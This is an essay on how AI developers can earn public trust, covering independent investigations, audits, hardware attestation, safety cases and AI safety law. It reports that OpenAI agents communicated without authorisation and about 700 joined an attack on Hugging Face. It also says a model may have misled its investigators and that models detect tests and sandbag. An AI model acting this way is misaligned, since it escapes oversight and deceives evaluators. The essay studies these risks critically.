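Cotra's example of evidence transparency is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra spent six days at OpenAI in July and August with a METR colleague and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The technology newsletter Platformer noted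 that OpenAI was not required to make so much public.

The investigators estimated that about 1,200 AI agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They quoted some of the agents' reasoning and explained where the data came from. They also described how they checked for gaps, by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. From this check, they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because the method was published, a sceptical reader can question it, which would be impossible if METR had just called its data "comprehensive".

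METR also disclosed that its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the records, which were too long for three people to read. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved, and METR withheld its own prompts and code. METR states at the start of the report that, except where the text notes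 otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, but readers have to take this on trust.

They also have to accept the limits of the investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. These did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though by its own account its agents had been communicating in unauthorised ways since May and went on breaking into its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more. A careful reader of the report can therefore form a good view of what the agents did in one week of July, and hardly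 any view of whether that week was unusual. (Whether METR is independent enough to be believed is a separate question.)

### A ladder of checkability

Suppose a developer says its new model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer can support this claim in several ways, each easier to check than the last.

If the developer offers only an assertion, readers must trust that it ran tests, that the tests were good, that it reported them honestly, and that it means the same thing by "meaningful" as they do.

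A score is more definite. The developer might report that the model failed all thirty attempts at a relevant task, and if this is a lie, a leaked file could expose it. But even an honest score can mislead. A model that succeeds in 9.5% of attempts will still fail thirty in a row about one time in twenty, and a model that can help with such a task once in ten tries could be very dangerous.

A developer can also run many tests and publish only the most flattering result. The candid developer in the worked example used a test that passes an unsafe system 20% of the time. If it ran five independent tests of this kind, an unsafe system would pass at least one 67% of the time. A listener who knew that the developer published only the best of the five would raise their belief in safety from 0.50 to 0.60, instead of 0.82.

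Fixing a threshold in advance prevents this. Before testing, the developer specifies the test, the models it applies to, and the result that would count as dangerous. Critics could catch xAI exceeding its limit on dishonesty because xAI had already published the limit. Its reply that the limit didn't cover coding models shows why developers have to name the models. Readers must still trust that the score is real, that the developer didn't try the test privately beforehand, and that the test is relevant to actual weapons.

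Experts can judge that last point if the developer publishes its method and sample outputs. They would want to know who the testers were, how long they tried, whether they used a version of the model without safeguards, and how they graded its answers. An expert might notice that the testers gave up after an hour, or that a grader had marked a useful answer as harmless. Readers still have to trust that the developer followed the method and chose typical samples. For biological weapons, nobody should publish the most informative samples.

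Outsiders who repeat a developer's test no longer have to trust the developer's account of the result, but they may still have to trust the developer about much else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors take what the company tells them largely at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The paper loosely estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next.

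Even the third level, with several auditors watching a company for years, wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the company would take any chance to deceive them, at least when the stakes are very high. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out serious deception, and the paper judges it infeasible today. So for now, outside audits can answer much ordinary distrust, but someone who suspects deliberate deceit can fairly object that the auditors assumed there was none.

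### Proof that the stated test ran on the stated model

An outsider who sends questions to a company's service can't normally tell which model is answering. Meta's leaderboard entry showed that a company may submit one version of a model and release another. Engineers are developing a remedy called hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what it ran.

Attestation depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Changing a file even slightly produces a completely different hash. The model and the test run inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip computes hashes of the software, the model and the test, then signs them together with the result, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published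 certificates. If the model the company later offers customers has a different hash, it is not the model that was tested.

The developer's announcement alone raised belief in safety to 0.56 for the listener who is 70% sure that the developer is a deceiver. If the same test came with a proof that the listener accepted, belief would reach 0.82, because a deceiver could no longer invent the result.

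*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

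*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot test of a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team put the model into an enclave with unpublished prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including chemical and biological hazards. The design hides the prompts from Google, so it can't train a model to pass, and hides the model from the evaluators, so they can't steal it. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit institute where Brundage now works, judged the answers. The paper reports a computing overhead of less than 5%. It doesn't give the model's results, so it is evidence that the procedure works but not that the model is safe.

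Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, openly state what outsiders must still trust. An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the cloud provider don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because replacing it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this. The pilot therefore offers little reassurance to someone who thinks Google would cheat. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation shifts the need for trust to the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the signature, rather than removing it.

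The technology is also hard to apply to the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that secure enclaves on graphics chips don't yet work across several chips, while companies train their leading models on hundreds or thousands. A regulator could use attestation to verify a limited test of a small model long before using it to verify how a company trained its best one.

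### Safety cases

A developer needs to argue that its tests support its conclusion, because even perfect proof that a test took place can't show this. Engineers in other dangerous industries write such arguments as safety cases, and leading AI developers have begun to include them in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting.

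A safety case for the biological weapons claim might rest on three statements: the model fails at the hardest steps, skilled testers tried and failed to draw out hidden abilities, and they tested the version on sale. The developer would set out the evidence for each one. If the testers were in fact beginners, a reader can see which statement fails and how that affects the conclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which the developer has to show that the risk stays below a maximum set by a regulator. The evidence could come from tests at first, and later perhaps from mathematical proofs.

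A safety case can look rigorous and still be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of ways an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability can fail, using cyberattacks as its example. The argument may be circular, as when a test's designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability it is supposed to measure. The developer may have looked only for supporting evidence. Or a key word may change meaning partway through. "Uplift", for instance, means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A developer might show that beginners get no uplift and then conclude that nobody does, though a trained biologist might get a great deal.

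Cotra's advice to produce evidence before checking claims applies less to biological weapons than to loss of control, because for biological weapons it is at least fairly clear what tasks a dangerous model could do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how public evidence can support a disputed warning. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could secure their own software. Sceptics saw this as advertising a product by calling it too dangerous to sell. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who suspected it was overhyped and complained, "we have this powerful model, but you can’t evaluate it yourself."

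Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one of these attacks from start to finish in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

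In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. Epoch built a single index from about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model exploits flaws, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

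Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 seemed as good as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found honest reasons for their mistake. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. In others, both models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

The evidence for Anthropic's claim about finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But a lot of new money was also going into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence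 that it was better at finding problems than the tools the maintainers already had. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its main advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

The evidence strongly supports half of what Anthropic claimed and leaves the other half uncertain. Neither Anthropic in its announcement nor the critics who called it hype made that distinction. We can't tell from Epoch's review why Anthropic made the announcement, since a true warning can also be good advertising.

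Epoch didn't test the model for its review, and some of the scores came from Anthropic or from companies that Anthropic had given access to the model. But Epoch listed its source for every test and explained its adjustments. For example, one test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its tasks were possible, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks and reported that any figure from 50% up would have led to similar results. Readers who disagree with that choice can recalculate the index with another number.

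### Secrets, expert readers and models that recognise tests

Some evidence, such as test questions about biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish. Enclaves let outsiders use secret questions without showing them to the developer, but the public still sees only the result. Both a responsible company and one with something to hide would keep dangerous material secret, so the secrecy is poor evidence either way. The company can at least say what kind of material it is withholding and let an outsider confirm the description.

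Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because the company decides what counts as a trade secret. OpenAI may have had good reasons to allow METR only thirty extracts, but readers don't know them and so can't assess them. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate secrets and conclude that publication alone can't produce well-judged trust in the most advanced AI. They want expert auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. That would get more evidence examined, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

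The same paper points out that much of the evidence needs an expert to interpret it. Very few people will read 91 pages about AI agents, and most of those who hear of the report will get it from a headline. But evidence can be useful to people who never read it, as long as capable critics do. It took only a few testers to expose Meta's leaderboard entry, and then everybody could know. Once the evidence is public, a person who still believes in a cover-up must also explain why rival companies and hostile academics have looked at it and kept quiet. By Keeley's test, such a theory needs much better evidence. Most people would still be trusting experts, though they could choose experts who have no tie to the company. (Whether openness actually makes distrustful people more trusting is a question for experiments.)

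The most serious difficulty is that models can undermine the evidence. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some can adjust their answers to seem less capable or better behaved. Suppose this raises the chance that an unsafe model passes a test from 20% to 60%. A pass would then raise the listener's belief in safety from 0.50 to only 0.60, even if everyone involved was honest and the chip's signature was valid. Monitoring models after release may not make up for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

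Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to the computations behind a model's answers. They could then look for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and alter its internal workings to see whether its behaviour changed. Apollo warns that without such access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but its reasoning holds for any evaluator. If the evidence must include a model's internals, full transparency is harder to achieve, because internals are among the things developers guard most closely.

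## The case for safety rules set and enforced by public authority

Published evidence can show people how dangerous a model is, but it gives them no say in whether the company releases it. Some critics of the industry think this is the deeper problem. They argue that a private company has no right to decide how much danger other people should live with, even if it tests its models carefully and reports the results honestly. They want legislatures to set the limits and officials who answer to voters to enforce them.

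### Why an honest reassurance may not be enough

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave may go years without a beating, but only because the master happens to be kind. People whom an AI model could harm are in a much milder version of this position. A careful developer may keep them safe for years, but they can't make it stay careful. The public had no vote, for example, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

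On this argument, people who impose risks on others shouldn't have the last word on the rules, but officials don't have to approve every risky act. Taken literally, the argument would seem to rule out even driving to work, which puts strangers at risk without their consent. Drivers don't need their neighbours' permission, but they do need a licence, have to keep to speed limits and may have to compensate anyone they injure, and public authorities made those rules.

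People who accept this can still disagree about whether it would be enough for courts to act after harm occurs. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, expects security laws to punish companies that neglect the problem, while safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it could pay, and only if victims can find out who harmed them. The advocates' reply is therefore strong for an AI catastrophe, which could cost far more than its developer is worth.

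A national or state law gives a voice to some of the people at risk, which is more than a company's policy does, but not to all of them. California's legislature answers to Californians, but someone could use a Californian model to engineer a disease that kills people anywhere. A Kenyan has no more say in a rule made in Sacramento than in one made at OpenAI's headquarters.

### What a fair procedure would involve

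American health insurers had a similar problem in the 1990s. When they refused to pay for some treatments, patients suspected them of putting profit first. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in *Limits to Health Care* (1997) that people who disagree about the right decision can still accept a fair way of making it. They said insurers should publish their decisions, along with reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. Patients should be able to appeal and bring new evidence, and someone should enforce these requirements.

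Tom Tyler's interviews about the police and courts suggest that people also want a chance to tell their side and an official who seems neutral. For AI, a fair procedure would let the people at risk speak before a release and would apply the same rule to a president's friends and critics. The decision-maker would explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Companies would need to be able to appeal a ban, and members of the public would need to be able to appeal a release.

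A company could do much of this voluntarily. It could hold hearings, publish its reasons and set up an appeals panel. But it would still be judging its own product, so it could hardly be neutral.

A chance to speak can also make a procedure seem fairer than it is. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students received targets for a task. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some gave none. Those who spoke afterwards thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. A consultation can therefore make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it.

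### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

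SB 53 makes a company's safety promises legally binding, but it lets each company, rather than the state, decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can change its risk thresholds as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of violating the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, could not bring a case under it. The advocacy groups that sued five developers in November relied on California's unfair competition law.

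Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, since most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident like the Hugging Face breach might count only if the models had deceived their own developer to get round its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk by doing so.

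New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as following the same template as California's law. New York allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

Illinois also adopted the template, in SB 315, and added an annual audit from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and that the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own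 framework, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a public registry of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The registry law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

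The European Union's AI Act gives officials the most power, at least on paper. The European Commission can demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or recall a model. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after hearing from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that didn't sign. Under the code, developers send detailed reports on their models to the Commission but publish only summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risk.

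| Arrangement | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | What the public sees | Who can check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, yearly incident totals | State officials, from what companies report | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Framework and similar summaries | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
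| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Framework, summaries, redacted audit report | An outside auditor every year from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but the Commission can overrule it | Some summaries | The Commission and experts it appoints | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
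| US government testing | The developer | Whatever the government publishes | Government testers | Voluntary changes |
| White House accord | The developer | Nothing specified | An outside auditor and a board committee | The board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |

The American fines are small for the largest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the EU Act, the same company could owe up to $1.5 billion.

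Enforcement can make a developer's reassurance more informative if it deters lying. The listener in the earlier worked example thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer would call its system safe whatever the tests showed. If the listener thinks audits and fines would make half of such developers report candidly, that chance falls to 35%, and the reassurance raises belief in safety from 0.50 to 0.66 instead of 0.56. If the listener thinks the Attorney General is part of the deception, the reassurance still raises belief only to 0.56.

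### When the government asks to be taken on trust

The US government tests AI models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so its testers can see more than most outsiders.

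The public learns little from most of this work. The announcement doesn't name the models or give results, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI relies on companies to improve their products voluntarily. It is also the industry's main point of contact within the government, which a suspicious person could take to mean that it works for the companies. Its testing may be sound, but citing it as reassurance is an appeal to authority if outsiders can't see what the government found.

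In August 2026 the White House also kept the rules themselves secret. An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework within 60 days that would let companies submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only potential participants would learn the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that came to Washington to review the draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

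The framework did badly by the standards of fair procedure. It gave a voice to the companies under review but not to the public. Because the rules were secret, outsiders couldn't check whether they were neutral. This mattered more because the government had already shown that it could stop a product. In June, Forlini recounts, it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. If it did this again under a secret standard, the public couldn't tell whether the company had failed a safety test or displeased the president.

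National security can justify some secrecy. Officials shouldn't publish their test questions about biological weapons, or unfixed software flaws. But they could say which models need a review, who carries it out and what happens to a model that fails, without helping anyone build a weapon. SB 53 similarly requires companies that remove information from a document to describe what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Forlini found it unclear whether national security was the White House's reason.

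In the 1990s, the British government's reassurances about the safety of beef turned out to be wrong. In May 1990, during an epidemic of "mad cow disease", the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. Six years later the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they had believed the risk was remote. But it called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake and reported that the public felt betrayed. The Food Standards Agency, which opened that year, took over food safety from the ministry that promoted farming, and its board meets in public.

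### A power to block releases

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States should go beyond disclosure and regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

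This would take the final decision away from developers, including Anthropic. None of the American arrangements in the table does that. Amodei also wants to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These conditions resemble the demand for neutral rules, and the secret framework two months later showed why someone might insist on them. He didn't propose a way for the public to challenge a release. He also didn't say how much risk is unacceptable, and the law's effect would depend largely on that threshold.

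The comparison with aviation also makes AI seem better understood than it is. Crash investigators have spent decades working out why aircraft fail, while loss of control over AI, as Cotra pointed out, still has no settled measure. Amodei himself recognises the danger of writing detailed rules too early. From his experience with Anthropic's own policy, he expects that minor rules could take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

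Even aviation regulators have relied too heavily on the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Most other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and a US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate. An AI regulator would have even more trouble staying independent, since so many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies it would oversee.

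### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the agreement calls for at companies training and deploying frontier models.

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
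- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both teams and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether governments should eventually write the measures into law.

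The accord leaves much else open. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, report to a regulator, or stop at a specified level of risk. The News International points out that the accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

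Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is a reason to worry about relying on the companies' word, since it makes their claims harder for anyone else to check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one", which is unlikely to reassure people who already think they are colluding.

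Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the idea was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as the companies intend (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). O'Neill would want the companies to aim for trustworthiness first. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't protect anyone if executives are free to ignore it, and under the accord only the company's own board can overrule those executives.

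The accord may still be useful. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already had several of the measures in place, but the accord gives outsiders a public list to hold them to. A journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that refused to answer would look bad. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

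### Asking the public

A citizens' assembly lets the public express more considered views than a poll does. Organisers choose people by lot, adjust the group to resemble the population, and give members time to question experts before they make recommendations. Several assemblies have dealt with AI, and their effects on policy have varied widely.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and a group of health researchers ran two five-day juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered the narrow question of whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator had the power to use these findings, and drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, published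 the following year.

Belgium's citizens' panel considered a broader question and had less influence. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU's Council, 60 people chosen by lot spent three weekends drawing up a vision for AI in Europe. But EU negotiators had settled the substance of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel met. Like the students who spoke after the experimenter had set their targets, the panel's members spoke too late to affect the main decision.

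Public deliberation probably had its clearest effect on legislation in Taiwan. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss AI and misinformation in online groups of about ten. Many participants supported making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements, which often used deepfakes of famous people. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, credits the assembly with helping to shape the law, but Tang's ministry organised the assembly, and scam advertisements were already unpopular.

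Companies have tried this as well. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast over 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The rules for Claude 3, a product it released the next year, included one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights. Anthropic decided which principle to keep, so the participants advised the company but gained no power over it.

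None of these groups set a limit on how dangerous a model a company may release. An assembly could set one in ordinary language. For instance, it could recommend the highest yearly chance of a mass-casualty accident that the public should tolerate, and leave experts to test whether a model stays below that limit. The assembly would need a legislature willing to adopt its recommendation.

### Capture, cost and partisan trust

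Companies could use public rules to shut out competitors by law, a risk that private promises don't carry. AI companies are trying to influence those rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint called for "reverse federalism", in which national law would follow the states' example. OpenAI also supported California's two auditing laws, according to Xinhua, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for adding to a patchwork of regimes.

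A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good or bad, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would hurt. The main duties in California and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An audit at the lowest level that Miles Brundage and his colleagues describe might cost $600,000, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company at that threshold and unlikely to drive anyone out of business. Amodei's essay sets its threshold by computing power rather than revenue, so a small company that trained a very large model could have to pay for the same tests as Google. A public subsidy for such tests would address much of this problem.

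The harder objection is that many people trust the government no more than they trust the companies. In Pew's February 2026 survey, somewhat more Americans doubted the government as a regulator of AI than doubted the companies. Yet large majorities say in polls that they want independent safety standards. They may want the rules but not trust whoever is in office to apply them fairly.

Executive orders do little to reassure such people, because the next president can cancel them. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that he created his own voluntary review 17 months later. A statute is harder to undo, and people can read it, challenge it in court and see who voted for it. Illinois's governor, like California's, is a Democrat, but LegiScan's *IL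 SB0315* lists the Illinois bill's sponsors as broadly bipartisan. The response to the first audit reports, due from 2028, will show whether Republican voters there trust the results more than they trust the governor.

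## What leads people to believe that institutions conspire

Published evidence and enforceable rules can win over people who suspect AI companies because of how the companies have behaved, but will do much less for people who would suspect any powerful institution regardless of its behavior. How many people belong to each group depends on what causes conspiracy belief. Many psychologists look for the causes in the believer's lasting traits and unmet needs. Other researchers look to experience, since people who have dealt with dishonest institutions have good reason to expect more dishonesty.

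### Needs and personality

The best-known psychological account, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017), argues that conspiracy theories attract people who want to understand confusing events, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of themselves and their group. A supposed plot by powerful outsiders explains why things are going badly and who is to blame. In the studies the paper reviews, conspiracy belief was stronger among people who felt powerless, had low incomes or had been on the losing side in politics.

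Conspiracy theories don't seem to satisfy these needs very well. In experiments, people who read about conspiracies felt less in control and were less inclined to vote. But most participants were students or members of survey panels who didn't already believe in conspiracies, so Douglas and colleagues leave open whether such theories comfort people who are really in trouble. They also acknowledge that political and corporate elites have repeatedly conspired against the public, and that conspiracy theories have helped to expose them.

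Some researchers doubt that the wish to understand is a major cause of conspiracy beliefs. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* points out that people who merely wanted an explanation for the COVID-19 pandemic would have had no reason to avoid particular news sources. It proposes that conspiracy-minded people see those in power as a threat and look for information that confirms this view.

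Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), in *The Conspiratorial Mind*, combined 170 studies, with 158,473 participants in total, to find out which characteristics go with conspiracy belief. The table gives some of the strongest and weakest correlations. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Characteristic | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Number of studies |
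|---|---|---|
| Seeing other groups as a threat | 0.56 | 5 |
| Proneness to delusions | 0.42 | 5 |
| Believing that the world is dangerous | 0.39 | 5 |
| Feeling that society has lost its shared norms | 0.34 | 12 |
| Feeling powerless | 0.28 | 9 |
| Trust | −0.26 | 40 |
| Reflecting before answering | −0.17 | 23 |
| Intelligence | −0.16 | 22 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | 29 |
| Openness to experience | 0.02 | 31 |

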